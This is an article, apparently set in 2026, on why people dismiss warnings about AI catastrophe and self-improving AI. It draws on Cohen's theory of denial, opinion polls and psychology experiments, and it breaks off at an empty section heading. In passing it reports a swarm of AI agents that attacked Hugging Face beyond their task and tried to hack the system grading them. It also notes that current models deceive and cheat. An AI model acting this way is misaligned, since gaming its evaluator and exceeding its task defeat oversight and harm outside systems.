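# Public denial of AI catastrophe risk and how people respond to warnings about self-improving AI

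## What counts as denial, and what the warnings say

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence (AI) on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital services or the permanent loss of human control. Human extinction is the extreme case. No such event has happened, but in 2026 several people who build the most capable AI systems warned publicly that one could happen, perhaps within a few years. Some members of the public reject the idea outright, and many who accept it do nothing about it. Social scientists call both responses denial, a concept they developed largely from cases of atrocity and later applied to climate change. How well the term fits AI depends on what the warnings claim.

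People in the field often express their worry as a single number, p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) range from 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, put it at 10% to 20% and added that anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess. People also use p(doom) for different events. Some mean extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Someone who thinks extinction has a 1% chance and loss of control a 20% chance could honestly report either figure.

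### An idea from 1951

Much of the worry about losing control concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then speed up the next round. The idea is far older than the technology: in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

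In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, imagined a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

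Good's argument requires a machine that outperforms everyone at everything, but later versions assume a less capable machine. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, estimated in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) that fewer than a hundred people drive the biggest advances in AI. A company whose AI matched those people could run thousands or millions of copies of it, and each generation could help design the next. Forecasts of the resulting speed-up ranged from a factor of two to a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year. In the same article, Ege Erdil, cofounder of the startup Mechanize, judged that AI models were still very far from doing fairly simple software engineering on their own, an assessment that soon became outdated.

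### The warnings of 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wrote that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its own next generation (quoted in Lockwood, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*). Anthropic published its evidence on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders.

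Favaro and Clark used "recursive self-improvement" narrowly, for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet," they wrote, and they did not think it inevitable. But they documented how much of the work people had already handed over. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though they warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

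They also reported a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, in which Claude must make a small AI training program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The best speed-up averaged about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another project, Claude agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) worked on the open research question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

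AI models are still weak at choosing what to work on. Anthropic's staff asked various models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A separate model, which could see how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time. So a good model can often improve on a researcher's poor decision, but it is still some way from replacing a researcher who makes good ones.

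Favaro and Clark sketched three futures. Progress might stall. AI might do most of the work while people keep setting the direction, which is where they thought the evidence pointed. Or AI might build its successors without human help, though they gave no date for this. They asked only that the world have the option of slowing or pausing, and expected Anthropic to use it if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Retellings went further. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, said the company was urging an industrywide pause. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, put a model that escapes human control "perhaps two years away". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reported that critics were unconvinced even by the original warning, but rejecting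 Goldstein's version is not the same as rejecting Anthropic's.

More people issued warnings over the summer. In August, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement on pacing, the deliberate control of the speed of AI development. According to Clark, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for it. An analysis on the blog Noahpinion separated three claims in the statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. A person can accept the first claim but dispute the other two. In early September, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment is the problem of making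 AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) interpreted Pachocki's statement as a sign that the industry's leaders were beginning to agree.

Then, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In a series of posts, reprinted at length in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), replied that Coxon was right about what AI developers believe. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade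 at above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Coxon's warning covered the period to the end of the decade, three or four years away, while Hubinger's covered ten years. Both were about systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon told CNN that current models might do a lot of damage to infrastructure but posed no risk of extinction. So anyone who says that today's chatbots cannot wipe out humanity agrees with both of them.

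Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that since roughly the summer AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also cited an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same failings could do much more, up to taking over the internet within six to 12 months. His argument needs both reasons, because the incident is his evidence that agents can misbehave in this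 way and the acceleration is his reason to think that agents able to do far more harm may come soon.

Amodei's claim about self-improvement is narrower than it may sound. He wrote that the process "is starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic. Three months earlier, Anthropic had written that it was not there yet. The two statements are compatible because Favaro and Clark meant a system that builds its successor alone, while Amodei meant the wider process in which AI speeds up the making of better AI and people still take part. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes his position as the view that self-improvement has begun but is not yet fully autonomous. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which makes sense only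 if the full version has not arrived.

Under the pacing Amodei describes, companies would keep training models but take the time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models do deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can learn from them, and he believed that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

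Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work within each company with an employee's access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei suggested, as part of the third step, a speed limit on self-improvement comparable to the SALT treaties that capped nuclear missiles during the Cold War, and he thought this was at the very edge of what is possible. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the essay the same day. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned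 whether the industry should police itself at all.

### Cohen's three forms of denial

The standard vocabulary for describing denial comes from Stanley Cohen, a sociologist who grew up in apartheid South Africa and later lived in Israel. In 1990 Cohen began work with the human rights researcher Daphna Golan on allegations that Israeli interrogators tortured Palestinian detainees. Officials and the mainstream public replied that it did not happen, that the organisation reporting it was biased, that something happened but it was not torture, and that it was justified anyway. The findings got enormous coverage, but public discussion soon stopped. In *States of Denial*, Cohen (2001) set out to explain such reactions and sorted them by what a person denies.

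Literal denial is the assertion that something did not happen or is not true. Someone who literally denies a danger says that it does not exist. For example, a person is in literal denial if they hear about the Hugging Face incident, refuse to read any account of it and announce that the AI companies made it up.

In interpretive denial, a person accepts the facts but describes them as something harmless or ordinary. Cohen's examples include officials who say "collateral damage" when soldiers have killed civilians. Amodei anticipated two such responses to the Hugging Face incident, that it was minor because it hurt nobody and cost little, and that it was the failure of a single company. He answered the second by saying that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Someone who looks into those incidents may still blame poor management at OpenAI, and further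 evidence could test that explanation. The same explanation is interpretive denial when someone uses it to dismiss the subject.

In what Cohen called implicatory denial, a person accepts the facts about a danger and their usual meaning, but not the practical or moral consequences that follow. Cohen's examples of typical phrases include "It's got nothing to do with me" and "Someone else will deal with it." Coxon's posts describe a possible example from inside the AI industry. People at Anthropic understand the stakes, he wrote, but keep racing because they believe that no one else will act responsibly. He urged researchers not to put their heads down just because they think it is all happening anyway.

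Whether Coxon's former colleagues belong in this category is open to argument. Favaro and Clark argued that if one lab stops alone, little changes except which lab leads. If they are right, continuing to work while pressing for an agreement is a judgement about consequences rather than evasion. Their critics look at how much they act on their stated belief. In November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it in research to improve future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer absurdly small compared with the danger it was meant to address. A member of the public who agrees that AI might kill everyone and never thinks about it again seems a clearer case, though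 Cohen allowed that doing nothing can be perfectly reasonable when a person has no means to help.

None of the three forms of denial implies that the person is lying. In Cohen's account, literal denial can be honest ignorance, avoidance of something unbearable, or deliberate deceit. He was most interested in the cases between ignorance and deceit, where people seem to both know something and not know it.

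### A loaded word

Calling someone a denier assumes that the danger is real. Cohen called a version of this problem the denial paradox. An observer who describes "I didn't know" as denial has already decided that the speaker did know. Cohen also granted that many denials are correct. A government that says there was no massacre may be telling the truth, and investigators can check.

Denial is harder to identify with AI. Cohen wrote about massacres, torture and famine, which leave witnesses and records. The warnings of 2026 mix claims about recorded events with forecasts. OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and Claude wrote most of the code that Anthropic merged in May. A person can deny those facts in Cohen's full sense. But a better than one in ten chance of extinction within a decade is a forecast, and specialists who have thought about it for years disagree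 enormously, so someone who finds Hubinger's number far too high may not be in denial.

Here, denial means only that a person avoids the evidence or its consequences. Disbelief that rests on stated arguments, and that would change with stated evidence, is reasoned doubt, even if events later prove it wrong. The same standard applies to agreement. Someone who adopts a p(doom) of 20% because a famous scientist mentioned it has examined the evidence no more closely than someone who laughs at the figure. Denial and doubt can look identical from outside. Cohen noted that silence may hide indifference or intense concern, and similarly, a respondent who tells a pollster that AI poses no serious threat may be in denial or may have reasoned doubts.

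## How many people dismiss the danger

Pollsters can count the people who reject a danger but cannot see their reasons. In most national polls in 2026, more Americans worried about an AI catastrophe than dismissed the possibility. The share who seemed to dismiss it ranged from a quarter to nearly three quarters, mainly because pollsters asked different questions.

### The polls of 2026

Fox News polled 1,004 registered voters between 28 February and 2 March, mostly by telephone, and asked how concerned they were that AI would eventually take control of humans. The poll found that 52% were extremely or very concerned and 47% were not very or not at all concerned. The margin of error was three percentage points, so voters were close to evenly divided.

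A month later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens online how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 18% were very concerned, 27% somewhat, 22% not very and 16% not at all, while 18% were not sure.

The September polls followed Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for pacing. From 13 to 15 September, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk. Politico added these together and reported that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* described this as fear, although respondents had rated the risk. The remaining 37% saw a lower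 risk, saw no risk or had no opinion.

Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults, on 30 September. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

Other autumn polls are less useful for counting people who dismiss the danger. Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. That question combines a view of the danger with a view of the companies, and "serious harm" could mean unemployment. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models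 acting on their own to harm people. This worry is closer to the warnings, but it could describe a single injury. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that the AP-NORC Center found in October that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast". A person could think so because of jobs, schools or electricity bills, without ever having considered extinction.

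### Why the answers differ so much

A quarter of the people in the Quinnipiac University Poll seemed to dismiss the danger. But Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. If everyone else was dismissing that risk, the dismissive share was 73%. The magazine The Argument ran that poll around the start of June, less than four months before Quinnipiac's, so it is unlikely that the gap arose because half the country changed its mind.

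One reason for the gap is that people can be very concerned about an outcome they think is unlikely. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone should answer no when asked whether extinction is likely, but may well say they are very concerned about it. Someone who accepts an estimate close to Hubinger's could give both answers. A pollster who asked only about likelihood would count this person as dismissing the danger.

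People can also think a disaster is likely without worrying about it. When YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens in April 2023 about nine possible causes of human extinction, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about one. But for AI, 44% thought extinction was at least somewhat likely and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. So the difference between concern and probability cannot fully explain the gap between 25% and 73%.

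The share of people who appear dismissive also depends on the answers a poll offers and how they are grouped. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the 35% who were "somewhat concerned" could be counted on either side. Counting them as dismissive raises that share from 25% to 60%. Fox News offered no middle answer, so mildly worried voters had to choose between "very" and "not very" concerned. In the Politico poll, the 63% falls to 37% without the people who chose "moderate", which could mean a 2% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another.

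The questions also describe different events. Saying that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival is a much weaker claim than saying it "will cause" the end of the human race, so it is not surprising that more people were concerned about the first. YouGov also let people say they were not sure, and nearly a fifth did, while only about 2% of the Quinnipiac sample gave no answer on the scale.

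None of these questions set a deadline, so worried respondents may not believe the warnings of 2026, which were about years, not centuries. Politico's 63% would include someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 2700, even if that person thinks Coxon was badly wrong. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 51% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within a thousand years, but only 18% thought so about the next ten years.

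People also tend to go along with whatever a question suggests, which survey researchers call acquiescence. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm, only 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, although 11% of the same sample had no concern at all about human survival. The two answers can be consistent, since harm is broader than extinction, but some people probably picked a listed option because it was easier than disputing the question. Agreement can also mean less than it seems to. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. It is sensible to expect both, but a poll with only the first statement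 would have made those people look like pessimists.

YouGov's 2023 poll gave a small sign that the questions themselves prompted some concern about AI. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it later asked about AI ending the human race, 46% were, even though AI is only one of the ways humanity could end.

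The same poll is also the best evidence that suggestion does not explain most of the concern. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults about extinction right after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected that this had frightened people. In the second poll, YouGov moved the "profound risks" question to the end, asked about likelihood first, let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI with the eight other causes. The share who were concerned was 46% both times. Respondents also told the threats apart. Two thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, but only a quarter about an alien invasion. One in ten expressed concern about all nine causes, which gives a rough idea of how many people say yes to everything.

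YouGov also tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Support for the pause was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it cited technology leaders who feared the risks, and 60% when it also cited their critics. Suggestive wording seems to change results by a few points, but they can change by tens of points depending on what pollsters ask people to judge and which answers count as dismissal.

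### Who dismisses it

YouGov published its April 2026 results by sex, age, party and education. The table combines "very" and "somewhat" concerned into one figure, and "not very" and "not at all" concerned into another. Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Group | Concerned | Not concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| Men | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| Women | 46% | 35% | 20% |
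| Aged 18–29 | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| Aged 30–44 | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| Aged 45–64 | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Aged 65 and over | 44% | 41% | 15% |
| Democrats | 52% | 36% | 12% |
| Independents | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Republicans | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| No college degree | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| College degree | 43% | 48% | 10% |

The margin of error was 3.8 points for the whole sample and larger for each group, so most of the differences between groups are too small to mean much. Men and women were almost equally concerned. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to be unconcerned, and independents differed mainly in being more often unsure.

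Dismissal varied most by education. Almost half of the graduates were not concerned, compared with about a third of everyone else. Other surveys, however, suggest that people more familiar with AI are more likely to be concerned. In late 2024, YouGov found that 36% of adults were concerned about AI ending the human race, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. The figure was 49% among those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In the 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never did. Neither survey tested what people knew about AI, and frequent users in 2023 were an unusual group.

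In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Three years later the gap had disappeared, because concern had fallen among the young and risen among the old. Yet Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI during the year, especially young adults. People can come to dislike AI for its effect on jobs while worrying less that it will kill everyone, so general attitudes towards AI are a poor guide to belief in catastrophe.

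Republicans and Democrats have switched positions on AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports that in 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. By June 2026, it was 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. Most of the change since 2023 came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found a similar switch in trust. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans.

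YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Conservatives seem to have become more comfortable with AI in daily life without becoming any less worried that it could end humanity.

How much the parties differ over the danger depends on the question. In the Fox News poll in March, Republicans were among the groups most worried about AI taking control of humans, at 58%, with very conservative voters at 63%. In the Politico poll in September, the figures in Blaze Media's account add up to 72% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 61% of Donald Trump's who saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In both groups, 17% thought it almost certain. The widest gap came the following week,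 from a vaguer question that didn't specify which risks it meant. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious".

A person's age, sex and party, even taken together, are weak evidence of whether they will dismiss a warning about AI. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies, tried to predict people's overall concern about AI from their demographics and explained only 8% of the variation. Women and spiritual people were slightly more concerned, and political alignment had no statistically significant effect.

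### Outside the United States

Surveys in other countries mostly measure general attitudes to AI, so they can show where people are warier but not how many reject the possibility of catastrophe. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, against 35% across continental Europe. Majorities of up to 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain considered AI harmful, while positive and neutral answers were more common among comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain. The article attributes the difference partly to Europe not leading the race to build frontier AI and having had less local conflict over data centres.

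Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, describes people in Southeast Asia as consistently the most optimistic about AI and those in North America and Europe as more sceptical. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain in the same September week as a series of warnings. People who are optimistic about AI don't necessarily deny its dangers, since a respondent in Jakarta may expect AI to improve schools and hospitals and also think that it could one day escape human control.

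### What changed during 2026

Fox News and Quinnipiac asked about different events and offered different answers, so the gap between Fox's 52% in March and Quinnipiac's 73% in September does not show that the warnings alarmed a fifth of the country. When pollsters repeated a question word for word, the results changed much less.

Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, after the warnings, 53% said so. The share telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since it began asking in March, but a three-point rise between two samples of this size could easily be chance. The Straits Times reported that most respondents (69%) in the same September poll had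 followed the story of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

Both repeated questions are about AI's everyday or present effects, which the warnings were not about. Someone could believe everything in Coxon's posts and still find AI useful at work. The closest comparison on extinction comes from YouGov, which found that 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned in April, and 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in September. Liberals and Democrats are overlapping but different groups, so these results suggest but don't establish that concern rose on the left.

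Concern has varied over time, which is a reason not to read too much into any single poll. When YouGov asked the extinction question in April 2023, 46% of respondents were concerned. That fell to 36% by late 2024 and was back at 45% in April 2026, before most of that year's warnings. Overall concern was almost unchanged after three years in which AI had become far more capable.

Fewer people dismissed the danger outright in 2026 than in 2023, and more were unsure. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 23% of adults were not at all concerned about AI ending the human race and 11% were not sure. In April 2026, 16% were not at all concerned and 18% were not sure. Both shares changed by seven points, but YouGov did not follow the same individuals, so it is unknown whether the people who stopped dismissing the danger became unsure.

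### How common literal denial is

Pollsters rarely include literal denial among the answers people can choose. YouGov included it in April 2023, and 10% of adult citizens said it was impossible for AI to cause the end of the human race. This is the most direct measure of literal denial of extinction risk here, but it is more than three years old.

More recent polls give similar figures but measure denial less directly. In 2026, 16% of YouGov's respondents in April and 11% of Quinnipiac's in September were not at all concerned. Some of these people will deny the danger, but others may accept it without worrying about it. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), an advocacy group's poll, came closer to asking whether a danger exists. It asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" by developing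 weapons of mass destruction or blackmailing users. Of these adults, 17% said no, 20% were unsure and 63% said yes. Because blackmail is far more believable than mass death, some of those who said yes may not believe in an AI catastrophe.

Some people probably dismiss the danger from AI for reasons unrelated to the technology. In the 2023 poll, 17% of people were not even somewhat concerned about any of the nine causes of extinction, including nuclear weapons. They made up nearly a third of everyone who was not concerned about AI.

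The best estimate is that about one American in ten rejects the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, and the share is unlikely to be much above one in six. Some of these people will have reasoned doubts, so fewer are in denial, but no poll has measured how many.

These figures cover extinction. None of the polls covered AI shutting down power grids or hospitals, which someone may accept as possible even if they think AI could not kill everyone. People can also be concerned about AI without worrying about the danger that the warnings stress most, AI that nobody controls. When asked to choose in the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. Most of that 52% probably worry about both, but someone who thinks of AI only as a weapon for people to use could tell a pollster that they are very concerned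 and still dismiss a warning about uncontrolled AI.

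## How people set aside frightening and unfamiliar risks

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for how people can reject a danger without weighing the evidence for it. Most came from research on other subjects, such as patriotism, smoke in a waiting room and climate change, and writers later applied them to AI. Experiments that directly test warnings about AI are newer, and some contradict the earlier explanations.

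### Avoiding thoughts of death

According to terror management theory, which social psychologists proposed in 1986, people become anxious whenever they are reminded that they will die. They first push the thought away, and a little later they relieve the anxiety by clinging to their culture's values, which give life a purpose beyond survival. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had imagined their own death expressed more pro-American beliefs than those who had imagined watching television.

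Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, applied the theory to AI. They argued that talk of extinction sets off these defences, so a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches the public's attention, but most people then dismiss it. They suggested that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such warnings. They also named a poor grasp of exponential growth and a lack of personal reference points as barriers.

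Hundreds of published experiments seemed to support terror management theory. *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (Burke, Martens and Faucher, 2010) pooled 277 of them and found a moderate average effect. But many such experiments had very few participants, and journals tend not to publish studies that find no effect. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues) repeated the 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. Because earlier replications might have failed for lack of expertise, some laboratories followed a protocol that experts on the theory had approved, while others designed their own.

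The effect did not appear with either kind of protocol. Participants who had thought about death preferred pro-American authors to anti-American ones by only 0.07 standard deviations more than other participants did. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.17, so the true effect could be zero and is very unlikely to be large. The average effect Burke and colleagues had found was more than ten times as big.

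Three supporters of the theory, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, objected that the team had not followed its own plan, which they interpreted as requiring at least 40 participants per condition in each laboratory. When they left out the smaller laboratories, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then analysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about which laboratories and participants to include. Most combinations gave evidence against the effect, which is a stronger result than failing to find it. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, one with 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and one with 784 Americans online.

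Reminders of death have some effect on what people think about. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had about 3,400 students in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain. Many of the students then completed word fragments such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six. They produced more when they started the word task immediately than when they read an unrelated article first, which is evidence against the idea that people begin by suppressing thoughts of death. Rife and colleagues suggested that thinking about death may not make people defend their worldview, or that the usual writing exercises may be too weak to have that effect.

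This evidence does not show that people face extinction calmly. Many Labs 4 measured attitudes to America, not belief in a danger, and plenty of people change the subject when someone mentions death. But Trippenbach and colleagues rely on the theory to explain why people reject warnings, and it cannot explain that if reminders of death do not reliably produce the defensive reaction. The claim that people cannot face extinction messages now needs evidence of how people respond to those messages.

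### What happens when people hear the warning

Most of that evidence suggests that warnings about AI make people more worried. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about catastrophic risks from AI, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or none. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, although readers found it less credible. After reading it, 9% rated the risk of an existential catastrophe "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it "extremely low" was only a third as large as in the control group. If the warning had made many people defensive, that share should have been larger than in the control group. Johanna advised caution about the results because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses.

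In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers rated AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was very strong, as the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had shifted than if they had not. The result for fears of losing control of AI was inconclusive, perhaps partly because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. The before-and-after comparison had no control group.

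People who hear the case in person can change their minds too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares, who runs an institute that warns of extinction from AI, gave a short talk, and Kestin then raised objections in a longer conversation. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

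Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. But the audience was not typical. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, a tenth of this audience's estimate before the talk. Some audience members may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

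All three studies measured views soon after the warning, and all the participants had agreed to read or listen. The studies did not measure how people respond when they see the word "extinction" in a headline and can scroll past. If people avoid the subject, they may do so at that point, which an experiment that pays them to read would not detect.

### Nothing in experience to compare it with

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that an AI catastrophe is hard to engage with because it would be unlike anything people have lived through. They cite the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. In a typical experiment, people remember more adjectives from a list if they have judged whether each one describes them. These experiments are good evidence about memory, but they don't show that people disbelieve warnings they can't relate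 to themselves.

Trippenbach and colleagues also note that few people searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. A parent can easily imagine losing a child. The researchers contrast AI with nuclear war, which the film *The Day After* made vivid for Americans in 1983. By then people had already seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

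Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, provide stronger evidence that people care more about harms that feel close to them. In three experiments, a total of 10,800 people saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Respondents were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. This could be because they have never experienced an existential harm, or because they sensibly see harms already happening as more certain.

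A story can partly make up for missing experience. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about one AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Every story raised concern. The most compelling one featured a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and was the only one not taken from the news. But people already know what poison does, and it may be harder to write an equally vivid story about a gradual loss of human control.

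### Assuming that tomorrow will be like today

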